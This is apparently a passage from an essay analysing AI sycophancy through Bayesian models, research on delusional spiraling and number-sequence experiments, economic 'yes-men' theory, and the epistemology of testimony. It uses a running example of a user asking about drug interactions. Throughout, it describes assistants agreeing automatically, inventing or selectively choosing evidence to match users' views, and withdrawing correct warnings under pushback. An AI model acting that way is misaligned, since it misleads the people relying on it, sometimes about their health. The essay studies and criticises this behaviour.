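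If 1,000 people in Maya's position each ask about a different pair of medicines, and 600 of them are right, the assistant will agree with 576 of those 600 and with 256 of the 400 who are wrong. Of the 832 people it agrees with, 69% are right, but anyone among them who takes it for a frank assistant will be 93% sure of being right.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) models sycophancy with a similar mixture. With probability λ, a response repeats the user's view, and otherwise it reports what the model's own evidence indicates. If a frank assistant agrees with probability a when the user is right and b when she is wrong, then

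likelihood ratio of agreement = [λ + (1 − λ)a] / [λ + (1 − λ)b].

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, as in Maya's case, the formula gives these results:

| Conversations with automatic agreement (λ) | Likelihood ratio of a "yes" | Maya's credence after a "yes" | Chance of a warning if the medicines interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 0.93 | 90% |
| 10% | 4.8 | 0.88 | 81% |
| 30% | 2.5 | 0.79 | 63% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.69 | 36% |
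| 90% | 1.1 | 0.62 | 9% |

Even occasional sycophancy makes an assistant's agreement much weaker evidence that the user is right. If the assistant agrees automatically in only one conversation in ten, the likelihood ratio falls by almost half, because a frank assistant would rarely agree with a mistaken user, and the automatic agreements roughly double how often that happens.

Better knowledge of pharmacology can't make up for automatic agreement. The numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least λ, so the ratio can't exceed 1/λ. If the assistant agrees automatically 60% of the time, its agreement can raise Maya's credence to at most 0.71, even if it never makes a mistake when it is frank.

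The 60% figure is within the range that *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) gives for leading models, an order-of-magnitude estimate of 50% to 70% based on a 2025 benchmark. Such estimates are only a rough guide to λ, because counting how often a model agrees with users doesn't show how often it would have agreed whatever its own evidence indicated.

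### Why a warning keeps its force

If the sycophantic assistant tells Maya that her medicines are not safe together, she should take this as seriously as a warning from a frank one. It disagrees with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 if she is right and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 if she is wrong. The ratio is 1/9, the same as for the frank assistant, so her credence falls to 0.14. The share of conversations in which the assistant agrees automatically does not affect this ratio, because it never issues a warning in those conversations.

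Sycophancy makes warnings rarer but no weaker as evidence. If the medicines interact, the frank assistant warns her 90% of the time and the sycophantic one 36% of the time. So she should pay close attention to a warning but not be much reassured if she doesn't get one.

This asymmetry would disappear if developers overcorrected and made an assistant that sometimes contradicts users automatically. Suppose it did so in 20% of conversations and was frank in the rest. It would then disagree with probability 0.28 if Maya was right and 0.92 if she was wrong, so a warning would lower her credence only to 0.31. Its agreement would keep its full force, for the same reason that a flatterer's warning does.

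### Asking again

Maya might hope to settle the matter by asking twice more in the same conversation. Suppose the assistant agrees all three times. Suppose also that automatic agreement, if it occurs, lasts for the whole conversation, and that a frank assistant's answers are independent of one another. Three agreements then have a likelihood ratio of

(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9³) / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1³) ≈ 1.49,

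and her credence is still 0.69. If she counts them as three frank reports, she multiplies her odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 and arrives at 0.999.

Three agreements are slightly weaker evidence than one. Even if Maya were right, a frank assistant that is wrong one time in ten would have a 27% chance of disagreeing at least once in three answers, so three agreements in a row make it more likely that the assistant is agreeing automatically. After ten agreements, her credence should be down to 0.65. These figures also assume that a frank assistant's answers are independent, but the same model is likely to repeat the same mistake. If a frank assistant always repeated its first answer, the ratio would stay at 1.5 however often she asked.

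Repeated agreement would be stronger evidence if each of the assistant's answers were independently either frank or automatic agreement. Three agreements would then have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.5³, or about 3.4, and raise Maya's credence to 0.84. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* makes this assumption, but for separate responses to the same prompt. In a conversation, the model's input includes Maya's opinion and the assistant's earlier agreement, so its answers are unlikely to be independent.

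If automatic agreement does last for the whole conversation, a single disagreement can restore the value of the other answers, because it proves that the assistant is being frank. Two agreements and one disagreement then have a ratio of 9 × 9 × 1/9 = 9. Maya's credence should be 0.93, well above the 0.69 that three agreements would give her.

This reasoning doesn't apply if the assistant first warns her and then backs down when she asks "are you sure?". It has probably started to echo her view midway through the conversation, so its change of mind is almost no evidence against the warning. If she lets the later answer cancel the earlier one, her confidence returns to 0.6 when it should be close to 0.14.

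Maya can also count her own opinion twice, even when the assistant was right to treat it as evidence. Suppose people who share her opinion have 1.5 to 1 odds of being right, and the published pharmacology favours safety with a likelihood ratio of 2. The assistant multiplies the two to get odds of 3 to 1, and tells her that the medicines are 75% likely to be safe. If she treats this as independent evidence and multiplies her own odds of 1.5 by 3, she gets 82%. The correct figure is still 75%, because the assistant's estimate already includes her opinion.

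Maya can't easily remove her own opinion from the estimate. Shapira and colleagues note that Bayes' rule would determine how far a model should move if we knew its initial confidence and exactly how informative the source was. She knows neither, and even if she did, the assistant might not have followed the rule.

### Evidence made to fit the user's view

When assistants agree with a user, they usually add reasons and examples, which can also be shaped by the user's opinion. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out how such examples affect someone who reasons correctly from them but doesn't know how the assistant chose them.

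In their model, a user starts with some data d₀ and has a credence p(h|d₀) in each hypothesis h. She picks one hypothesis, h*, with a probability equal to her credence in it, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores this and shows her data from the real world. As these accumulate, her beliefs converge on the hypothesis that best predicts them, which is the true one if she has considered it. A sycophantic chatbot instead shows her a piece of data d₁ drawn from p(d|h*), meaning the data one would expect if her hypothesis were true. She takes it for real-world data and applies Bayes' rule:

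p(h|d₀, d₁) = p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀) / Σ p(d₁|h′) p(h′|d₀),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses h′.

To find her average credence afterwards, we weight her credence after each possible result by how often that result occurs. The chatbot shows her d₁ with probability Σ p(d₁|h*) p(h*|d₀), where the sum is over all the hypotheses she might have told it. This sum is also the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. That leaves p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀), which adds up over all possible data to p(h|d₀), the credence she started with.

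We can check this with invented numbers. Suppose Maya asks for reports from patients who took both medicines, and such reports are favourable 80% of the time if the medicines are safe and 20% of the time if they interact. Her credence that they are safe is 0.6, and she tells the chatbot that they are safe with probability 0.6 and that they interact with probability 0.4. It then produces a favourable report with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, whether or not the medicines are safe. A favourable report raises her credence to 0.86 and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.27. The average is 0.56 × 0.86 + 0.44 × 0.27 = 0.6, her original credence.

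Yet each user becomes more certain. If Maya says that the medicines are safe and asks for ten reports, about eight will be favourable, and her credence will rise above 0.999. Of 100 people who start with a credence of 0.6, about 60 will end up almost certain that the medicines are safe and about 40 almost certain that they interact, though their average credence will still be 0.6.

Batista and Griffiths say such a user is likely to become increasingly confident in an incorrect hypothesis, but the derivation shows only that she is no more likely to settle on the right hypothesis than she was at the start. If 95% of people start with the right hypothesis, about 95% will end up with it, and they will have gained only confidence.

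The result about averages also assumes that the user picks her hypothesis in proportion to her credences. Many people would instead name the one they think most likely. If everyone in a group with a credence of 0.6 told the chatbot that the medicines were safe, their average credence would rise from 0.6 to 0.74 after one report, so the group would drift towards the view it already favoured.

The most important assumption is that the user doesn't know about the bias. If Maya knew that the chatbot wrote its reports to match what she had told it, each report would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and her credence would stay at 0.6.

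### An experiment with number sequences

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction on 557 people from Prolific, an online platform for paid research. They adapted psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 game, in which players see the numbers 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind them. Players typically guess something narrow, such as even numbers that go up by two, and test it with examples that fit, such as 8-10-12. Wason's rule was any three increasing numbers, so these tests kept confirming guesses that were too specific.

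In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the examples. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The first sequence was always 2-4-6.

Batista and Griffiths assigned participants to five versions of the chatbot. The confirming version chose sequences that fitted both the participant's guess and the true rule, while the disconfirming version chose sequences that fitted the rule but not the guess. The random version took sequences from a prepared list of even numbers, regardless of the guess. The default version had no instructions about how to choose sequences. Neither did the agreeable version, but it was told to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent.

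Participants found the rule most often with random sequences (29.5%), followed by the disconfirming version (14.1%), the agreeable one (11.8%), the confirming one (8.4%) and the default one (5.9%). Confidence rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming version and 5.4 points with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming version and 56.8 points with random sequences. The loss of confidence was mostly appropriate, since about 70% of the people who saw random sequences still had the wrong rule at the end.

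The confidence results support the model well. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose 10.5 points with the confirming version and fell 15.8 points with the disconfirming version. The increase didn't require false information, because every sequence in the confirming version fit the rule.

The results for discovery are less clear. Batista and Griffiths predicted that people would find the rule less often with the confirming version than with the disconfirming one, but the difference of 5.7 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The default version did significantly worse than the disconfirming one, but only narrowly, on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The large gap between the default version and random sequences has much stronger statistical support, but it comes from an exploratory analysis.

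Random sequences worked about twice as well as deliberate contradiction, possibly because the contradictions were still based on the guess. If someone guessed "goes up by two", the disconfirming chatbot might offer 2-8-14, which rules out that guess but still suggests that the numbers go up in equal steps. A list prepared without regard to the guess could rule out several such ideas at once. If this is right, a user like Maya would gain more from an assistant that ignored her opinion than from one that argued with it.

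Dropout was higher in the random version, where 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming version. People who were stuck may have been more likely to give up, which would make random sequences look better than they were. But dropout probably doesn't explain the main gap. Even if 16% of the random group had left without finding the rule, its discovery rate would fall only to about 25%, still four times the default rate. Batista and Griffiths also departed from their registered plan by using a different AI model to score the guesses, recovering partial data from people who hadn't finished, and changing one statistical test.

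The researchers conclude that the default chatbot behaved like the confirming one. Their evidence on confidence is convincing, because the results for these two chatbots were close together and far from those for the other versions they report. Their comparison of discovery rates shows little, because they counted any difference of less than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, and both groups' discovery rates were below 11.9%.

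It is also unclear whether the default chatbot was being sycophantic. Batista and Griffiths suggest several possible causes, including training on human ratings. They also suggest that the model may have taken a request for help as a request to verify the guess. People test their own guesses with examples that fit, even when nobody is trying to please them, and a model trained on human writing might do the same. The effect on the user would be the same whatever the cause. The task was short and low-stakes, with a median time of 5.4 minutes, so it can't show how people would react to months of agreement about something they care about.

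### Delusional spiraling

Some people have become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. Chandra and colleagues call this "delusional spiraling" and describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. The researchers asked whether such spiraling could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly.

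In Chandra and colleagues' model, a user is unsure about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In each round she states an opinion, chosen with probability equal to her credence in it. The chatbot then privately collects two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece points towards the truth with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4, so a single piece has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The chatbot responds sycophantically with probability π in each round, and impartially otherwise. An impartial response truthfully reports a piece picked at random. A sycophantic response reports whatever best supports the opinion she stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π.

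They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the false answer. A user who starts at 0.5 and trusts the chatbot reaches that point once she has heard twelve more reports for the false answer than for the true one. The model's numbers imply that this happens in fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot. With a chatbot that always responds sycophantically, it happens in half of them. The conversation then contains no information about the world, and the opinion she states first determines which answer she ends up believing. Even at π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot.

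A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused spirals, but fewer. Random errors partly cancel out, whereas sycophantic ones push the user further towards what she already thinks. She is then more likely to state the same opinion in the next round, and the chatbot supports it again.

Chandra and colleagues also tested a chatbot that could report only true evidence but could choose which piece. It caused fewer spirals, but the rate still rose with π. Suppose vaccines are safe and the user has just said they are dangerous. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, and the chance that at least one suggests danger is 1 − 0.6² = 64%, so it can usually support her mistake with something true. A user who knew that the chatbot always chose supportive evidence when it could would be able to correct for this by giving slightly less weight to evidence that supported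 her and more to evidence that didn't, because the chatbot would report evidence against her view only when both pieces went against it.

Chandra and colleagues also gave the user a correct understanding of how the chatbot chooses its reports, including that it may be sycophantic, but she had to work out during the conversation how often it was. Spirals became much rarer at every value of π. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, and declined from 0.6 upwards. The user can detect a chatbot that flatters most of the time, but one that flatters occasionally is honest often enough that she is right to give its reports some weight, and this sometimes misleads her.

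When π was 0.2 or higher, spirals were significantly more common for the informed user with a chatbot that selected among true facts than with an impartial one. The selective chatbot also misled her more effectively than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect than invention.

There is a strict limit on how often an informed user can spiral, although the paper's title could suggest that knowing about sycophancy helps little. Her odds in favour of the false answer start at 1. If she understands the chatbot correctly, these odds still average 1 after any amount of evidence. Since they can't be negative, they can reach 99 in at most one case in 99, a result known as Ville's inequality. She therefore spirals in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the rates of sycophancy she considered possible. This limit doesn't apply to a user who trusts the chatbot,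 because she misunderstands where its reports come from. Chandra and colleagues answer the concern that such rates are small by pointing out that even a tiny increase in risk affects many people when a chatbot has a billion users.

Real users may do worse than this. Both Torres and Allan Brooks, who came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, suspected at some point that their chatbots were flattering them, but carried on. Their suspicion fell far short of knowing exactly how a chatbot selects its evidence. But real users also have an advantage over the user in the model, because they can call a friend or look things up.

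Chandra and colleagues compare their result to "Bayesian persuasion", an idea from the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, to explain how a source can influence someone who knows its strategy. For example, a prosecutor can increase the share of defendants a judge convicts by choosing how to investigate, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) explains that the persuader often does best by being partly transparent, since concealing everything would give the judge no reason to change her mind.

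Maya's example works the same way. Suppose she and 999 others in her position will take their medicines together only if their credence is at least 0.65. After talking to the frank assistant, 580 of them take the medicines, including 40 whose medicines interact. The sycophantic assistant agrees with 832 people, who all discount its answer correctly, arrive at a credence of 0.69 and take the medicines, including 256 whose medicines interact. Nobody has reasoned badly, but more than six times as many people take medicines that interact. If they required a credence of 0.75, the sycophantic assistant would persuade nobody. Unlike a prosecutor, who plans this kind of influence, an assistant can have it without anyone intending it.

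There is some evidence that the feedback loop exists outside simulations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed real conversations between chatbots and people with delusions, in which 15.3% of the people's messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the conversations significantly better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the person. Because all these conversations involved delusions, we can't use them to estimate how often spirals occur. The better fit also doesn't prove that the chatbots' messages caused the people's later ones.

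Sycophantic answers don't always push people towards extremes. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which talking to a sycophantic chatbot made participants' behaviour less polarised on average. This is compatible with the models if the chatbot's answers leaned towards the user's view but still included opposing points she hadn't thought of.

### Yes-men

Economists have studied a similar problem in companies. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm evaluates their performance subjectively. In his model, this incentive arises because the firm is trying to make them work hard, so it can exist even when the supervisor isn't vain.

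Suppose a manager wants to know how many units of a new product her firm will sell. She has a rough estimate and asks a worker to investigate. She can't observe how hard he works, and the true figure won't be available in time to judge him. *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013) summarises a model in which she rewards the worker when his report is close enough to her own estimate. This encourages him to work, because two careful estimates of the same quantity tend to be close. But it also encourages him to find out what she thinks and move his report towards it.

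The manager then counts her own opinion twice, much as Maya does. Say she expects sales of 140,000 and the worker's research suggests 100,000. If both estimates are equally good, she should settle on 120,000. But if the worker guesses her estimate and reports 120,000, and she averages this with her own figure, she ends up at 130,000.

Training on human ratings can create the same incentive to agree, since raters who can't check an answer may judge it by what they already believe. Unlike the worker, who has to guess his manager's opinion, an assistant can often find the user's opinion in the question.

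In *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson points out that Prendergast's model doesn't quite fit real yes-men. A boss in the model should hide her opinion for as long as possible, but real bosses with yes-men tend to announce theirs. He suggests that these bosses may want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Maya has a more innocent reason for revealing her opinion, since people normally say what they think when they ask for advice.

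Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed instead that a firm can design contracts under which workers both make an effort and report truthfully. Applied to assistants, their result suggests that sycophancy may come from how developers reward answers, and that developers needn't stop rewarding answers to avoid it. But an incentive that works on an employee who understands his contract may not have a counterpart in training a language model.

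Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2016) later modelled ingratiation in *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations* and found that the worker reports an opinion somewhere between his own and his manager's. If she knew how far he had moved, she could work out what he really thought. In the sales example, a manager who knew that he had moved halfway towards her 140,000 could work back from his report of 120,000 to his real estimate of 100,000. She usually can't do this exactly, because the distance depends partly on how hard he worked, but she can estimate his opinion. Maya can't do the same with a bare "yes", because an automatic "yes" is identical to a frank one. If she knows exactly how often the assistant agrees automatically, she can give its answer less weight, but she still can't recover what it would have told her if she had kept her opinion to herself.

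## Is a user justified in believing a pleasing answer?

Maya can't tell from a bare "yes" whether the assistant assessed her medicines or only agreed with her, but she has to decide whether to believe the answer. Whether her belief would be justified depends partly on the assistant and partly on what she knows, or should know, about it.

### Does a listener need reasons to trust?

David Hume thought that we rightly believe reports only because we have seen that they usually match the facts. Thomas Reid argued that trust doesn't come from experience, because small children have the least experience yet trust what adults tell them the most, and experience teaches them to hold back. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces the modern debate to Hume and Reid.

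Anti-reductionist philosophers, who side with Reid, think people have a default right to believe what others tell them. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the principle that a hearer is justified in believing what a speaker says if the hearer has no undefeated defeater, meaning no standing reason to think it false or unlikely to be true. Reductionists, who side with Hume, think the hearer also needs positive reasons to consider the testimony reliable. These reasons can't ultimately come from more testimony, so justification from testimony reduces to what perception, memory and inference provide.

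Reductionists have trouble explaining why a traveller in a foreign city seems justified in believing a stranger's directions to her hotel when she knows nothing about him. Anti-reductionists have trouble with an example of Jennifer Lackey's, in which aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English and reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but it would be irrational to believe it. An AI assistant falls somewhere between the stranger and the aliens, because it writes fluent English and often gives correct answers, but a new user has little idea what determines those answers.

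Some reductionists require only reasons to think that testimony is generally reliable. Critics reply that testimony varies too much for a general judgment, since people are excellent sources on the music they like and often poor ones on politics. The claim that AI assistants are usually right has the same problem, because it covers both open questions and questions that reveal the answer the user hopes for. Local reductionists instead require reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, which is more useful in Maya's case.

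### What three users may believe

Suppose first that Maya has never heard of sycophancy. An anti-reductionist will say that she is justified in believing the "yes", provided that the default right covers machines. A reductionist will ask for her reasons. Most of what people know about the accuracy of assistants is itself testimony, from friends, news reports and developers. Her own experience might give her better reasons. If she has checked twenty of the assistant's answers against package leaflets and timetables, and nineteen were right, she has a fair sample as far as she can tell, and a local reductionist can accept her belief as justified. If she has never checked any answers, the reductionist will say that her belief is not justified.

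Lackey's own view combines the two. The listener needs only enough reason that trusting the speaker is not irrational, but the speaker must actually be reliable. Maya may well meet the first condition, but an assistant that agrees with whatever she says fails the second. On this view, her belief is therefore unjustified, through no fault of hers.

Suppose she has read that assistants tend to agree with their users. She now has a defeater, and she loses her default right to believe the answer unless something removes that defeater. She therefore needs a positive reason to think that this answer is an exception, which reductionists required from the start. Her twenty checks may not provide one, because if she revealed her opinion in only three of those conversations, only those three show how accurate the assistant is after she has done so.

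She loses more justification the more often she should expect automatic agreement. With the figures used earlier, her credence should still rise from 0.6 to 0.88 if the assistant agrees automatically in one conversation in ten, but only to 0.69 if it does so in six in ten. A credence of 0.88 might justify her in believing that the medicines are safe, but 0.69 is too low for a decision about mixing drugs.

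Finally, suppose she has noticed sycophancy in this conversation. The assistant warned her, she asked "are you sure?", and it withdrew the warning. Such a reversal is almost no evidence against the warning, so she is not justified under either theory in believing that the medicines are safe. If she had noticed only that the assistant praised her question, the case against her being justified would be weaker, since an assistant can praise a question and still be right about the pharmacology.

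A mistaken doubt can also undermine a user's justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguish psychological defeaters, which are doubts the hearer has, from normative defeaters, which are doubts she ought to have. A psychological defeater counts simply because she has it. Suppose Maya's assistant doesn't flatter people, but she believes a false rumour that it does. She is then not justified in believing its correct answer, while a neighbour who has never heard the rumour may be. Even accurate publicity about sycophancy therefore makes frank assistants less useful to people who can't tell them from sycophantic ones.

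### Should users know about sycophancy by now?

The GPT-4o episode of 2025 brought sycophancy to public attention, and OpenAI itself described the fault. Someone might conclude that every user should now doubt an assistant that agrees with her, and that no user still has a default right to believe it.

Whether this follows depends on what evidence counts as a normative defeater. The examples in the encyclopedia's notes concern evidence that the hearer already has and fails to take seriously. If only such evidence counts, a newspaper that Maya never opened does not weaken her justification, but her own conversations might. If the assistant has called each of her last fifty questions excellent, she has good reason to suspect that it says what will please her, whether or not she has drawn that conclusion.

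A stricter standard also counts information that she should have obtained. The unread warning on her discarded medicine box is a plausible example, because it concerned her tablet and she had it in her hand. News about sycophancy is much less direct, because it concerns assistants in general. A reader who followed the GPT-4o story to the end also learned that OpenAI had withdrawn the faulty update, and could reasonably think that the company had solved the problem.

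For these reasons, it seems too strict to say that publicity has removed the default right for everyone. Publicity has probably removed it for people whose work requires them to know their tools, such as a pharmacist who uses an assistant to check interactions for customers. High stakes also strengthen the duty to find out, so Maya has less excuse when she asks about medicines than when she asks about a film. If the app printed a notice beside each answer saying that it tends to agree with users' stated opinions, she would be much like someone who ignores the warning on the box.

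### Monitoring the speaker

In *Unreliable Testimony*, Elizabeth Fricker considers what listeners must do if knowledge has to be safe from easy error. Because people sometimes lie or make mistakes, most listeners could easily hear something false. A listener then gains knowledge only if she has what Fricker calls an effective filter, a way of receiving testimony that would stop her from believing any false statement she might easily encounter. The filter can work without her awareness. Fricker also questions whether knowledge from testimony must always meet so strict a condition, but she thinks listeners who lack such a filter should often try to do better.

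Whether a filter works depends on the surroundings. In one of Fricker's examples, a teenager called Ella has honest friends who blush and stumble on the rare occasions when they lie, and she always notices. Her family moves, and at her new school many of the pupils lie often and well. Ella is as perceptive as before, but her filter no longer works. Something similar happened to ChatGPT users in April 2025, when OpenAI changed the model they were talking to.

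Experiments on lie detection seem to show that hardly anyone has an effective filter for lies. In a typical study, people watch strangers speak briefly and try to pick out the liars from their behaviour. They do badly, and they rely on unreliable signs, such as whether the speaker keeps eye contact. Joseph Shieber has used these results to argue that ordinary listeners don't monitor effectively for honesty.

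Fricker answers that the experiments remove most of what people normally rely on. Outside the laboratory, a listener knows what sort of person is speaking, may know his record, and can ask whether he has a motive to lie. The listener can also treat a statement with caution, neither accepting nor rejecting it. Fricker suggests that judging everyday listening by these studies would be like testing eyesight in a room full of holograms and trick mirrors and concluding that vision is unreliable. She adds that the findings are mixed, since some people do quite well and feedback helps people recognise a particular person's lies. She does not claim to have shown that most people's filters work.

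Her defence of ordinary listeners is convincing when the speaker is a person, but it gives little support for trusting assistants. A pleasing answer may show no hesitation or embarrassment. Asking about motive is also misleading, because Maya will conclude that a program has nothing to gain by telling her that her medicines are safe, and will be less cautious. She would do better to ask whether it would have given a different answer if she had stated the opposite opinion. Users also get little feedback, because they seldom check an answer that confirms what they already think.

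Even if Maya cannot recognise pleasing answers, she could decline to raise her confidence whenever the assistant confirms an opinion she has shown it. This filter is crude because it also discards honest confirmations. But Fricker points out that suspending judgement in doubtful cases can give a listener an effective filter, so that the statements the listener accepts can count as knowledge. By ignoring confirmations, Maya might gain knowledge from the assistant's warnings and from its answers to questions that were really open.

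Reductionists are no longer the only philosophers who think listeners should monitor speakers. Fricker once argued that anyone who accepts a default right to believe what others say must give up any duty to monitor. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson replied that anti-reductionists can also require listeners to be alert to warning signs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of this exchange is probably about who may use the label "anti-reductionist".

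One of Lackey's cases shows why alertness matters even when the speaker is telling the truth. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said, whatever the evidence against it. Kevin truthfully tells Quinn that he is moving to Brooklyn. Quinn has no reason to doubt this, but Lackey denies that he knows it, because no evidence could have changed his mind. Someone as devoted to an assistant as Quinn is to Kevin would not gain knowledge from it even if its answers were frank.

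### Blameless, justified and knowing

A person can hold an unjustified belief without being to blame for it. Suppose Maya has a high fever and doesn't take in that the assistant has just withdrawn its warning. Nobody would blame her for believing its final "yes", but her evidence doesn't support it.

She can also be justified without having knowledge. If she has never heard of sycophancy and the answers she has checked have usually been right, she has done all anyone could reasonably ask, but her belief about the medicines is still true by luck. Fricker makes the same point about liars. A skilled liar may show no sign of lying, so even the most responsible listener can believe him.

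Philosophers disagree about whether this careful but unaware Maya is justified. A process reliabilist would say she is not if asking an assistant after stating a view produces too many false beliefs. Others find it harsh to call a belief unjustified because of a defect the believer couldn't have discovered. Either way, she lacks knowledge, and her risk of harm is the same.

Fricker objects to the default right partly because it would produce many justified true beliefs that aren't knowledge. Sycophantic assistants produce many such beliefs. In the earlier example of 1,000 people asking about their medicines, the sycophantic assistant agreed with 832, of whom 576 were right. If none of them had heard of sycophancy, the default right would make all 832 justified, but none of the 576 would have knowledge by Fricker's strict standard, since each could easily have received a false confirmation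 and believed it. An anti-reductionist could answer that the fault lies with the assistant rather than the theory. In a town where most of the clocks had stopped, visitors would also have many justified true beliefs about the time that weren't knowledge.

### Do the usual checks work?

People have ordinary ways of deciding whether to believe an unfamiliar claim they find online. Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots frustrate five of them.

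People consider whether a source has authority. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't have any, because it models how people talk but not the world they talk about. People also notice whether the writer sounds like an expert. This normally works because people who learn to talk like physicists usually pick up some physics, but a chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge. They also ask whether the claim itself is plausible. Magnus accepts that this can expose nonsense, such as ChatGPT's claim that the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. But he denies that plausibility is a reason to believe a chatbot, because its output doesn't distinguish a guess from an assertion.

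A fourth method, which Magnus calls calibration, is to test a source on what one already knows and then trust it on the rest. This is reasonable with a human expert, whose knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where one's own does. But ChatGPT could answer well about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy of science, and then answer terribly about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a closely related label that appears in only a handful of papers. The last method is to compare several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or the same one several times, is little better than asking once, and that anyone who will consult traditional sources anyway hardly needs the chatbot.

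Magnus's examples come from models of 2023, and some of his claims are too strong. A printed table of drug interactions can't care about truth either, but it has authority because pharmacologists compiled and checked it. The claim that a chatbot has no notion of true and false also fits poorly with Pandey's findings. Poor calibration is a matter of degree, and it is least severe on subjects where researchers have tested the model. Using a chatbot alongside other sources also makes sense, because checking an answer is often quicker than finding one. Magnus himself says that his survey doesn't prove that chatbots can't be trusted, and that people can combine the methods.

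However, his argument is stronger for pleasing answers than for the chatbot he discusses, which is indifferent to the truth. Checking for plausibility will catch some of that chatbot's errors, but a pleasing answer will nearly always seem plausible to the user because it agrees with what she already believes. Calibration can fail in the same way. If Maya tests the assistant on three interactions that her pharmacist has explained to her, and mentions what the pharmacist said, the assistant may get all three right by repeating her.

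In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues start from Alvin Goldman's advice on how laypeople can judge experts, for example by their record, their biases and what other experts think of them. They find these tests hard to apply when nobody outside the company knows what data a model was trained on. But they think users can still check whether an answer fits what they already know, and compare it with other sources. The first check helps catch invented facts but is nearly useless against sycophancy, because a sycophantic answer is adapted to what the user already believes. The second works as long as the other source hasn't also adapted its answer to the user.

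Magnus concludes that people shouldn't trust chatbots unless they have a reason they can explain clearly. This amounts to reductionism about chatbots. Even an anti-reductionist could accept it, because a default right to believe other people needn't extend to machines.

### Can a chatbot's answer justify a belief?

Schneider (2024), in *Chatbot Epistemology*, argues that ordinary users don't get justified beliefs from chatbots on either of the main theories of justification. She thinks chatbots fail the reliabilist test because of their inventions, biases, erratic behaviour and sycophancy. Internalists require reasons that the believer is aware of. Schneider says that to have such reasons, the user or an expert they rely on would have to know how the system produced the answer, where its "reasons" came from, that nobody had tampered with it, and how to trace the cause of a wrong answer. Users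 can't do this, and even experts struggle to.

Schneider's list of faults doesn't establish that a system is unreliable, because it doesn't show how often the system is wrong. Eyesight is reliable although it is subject to illusions. She says that the verdict should depend on the system, and it should also depend on how the user asks. If a model rarely errs on open questions, a user could be justified in believing its answers to them, but the model could still be a poor guide for anyone who has just stated an opinion.

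The four internalist conditions would also rule out trusting human experts. Maya doesn't know how her pharmacist's brain produced an answer, and couldn't trace the cause if it were wrong. Schneider accepts that people can rely on doctors and textbooks, so a listener evidently doesn't need to understand how a source works. It should be enough that someone competent has tested it. Schneider reasonably points out that companies keep much of the relevant information to themselves and have an incentive to play down defects. Heersmink and colleagues add that no expert can currently take responsibility for everything a chatbot might say. But outsiders can measure how far a model's answers follow its users without knowing how the model works, as several studies described earlier did.

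Schneider also raises what she calls the challenge of diachronic justification. When a developer changes a model's parameters, the result is strictly a different system, so evidence about the old one doesn't carry over without further study. Taken literally, this is too strict, because the slightest adjustment would make a week-old test worthless. We don't discard everything we know about a pharmacist after she attends a course. But the worry is realistic for sycophancy, as the GPT-4o update showed.

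The challenge also applies to reasons for distrust. Heersmink and colleagues report that in March 2023 ChatGPT dated the *Mona Lisa* to 1815, about three centuries after Leonardo painted it. In July it gave 1502. The March error was a good reason to stop trusting ChatGPT at the time, but that reason was weaker by July.

### Why an agreeing source looks accurate

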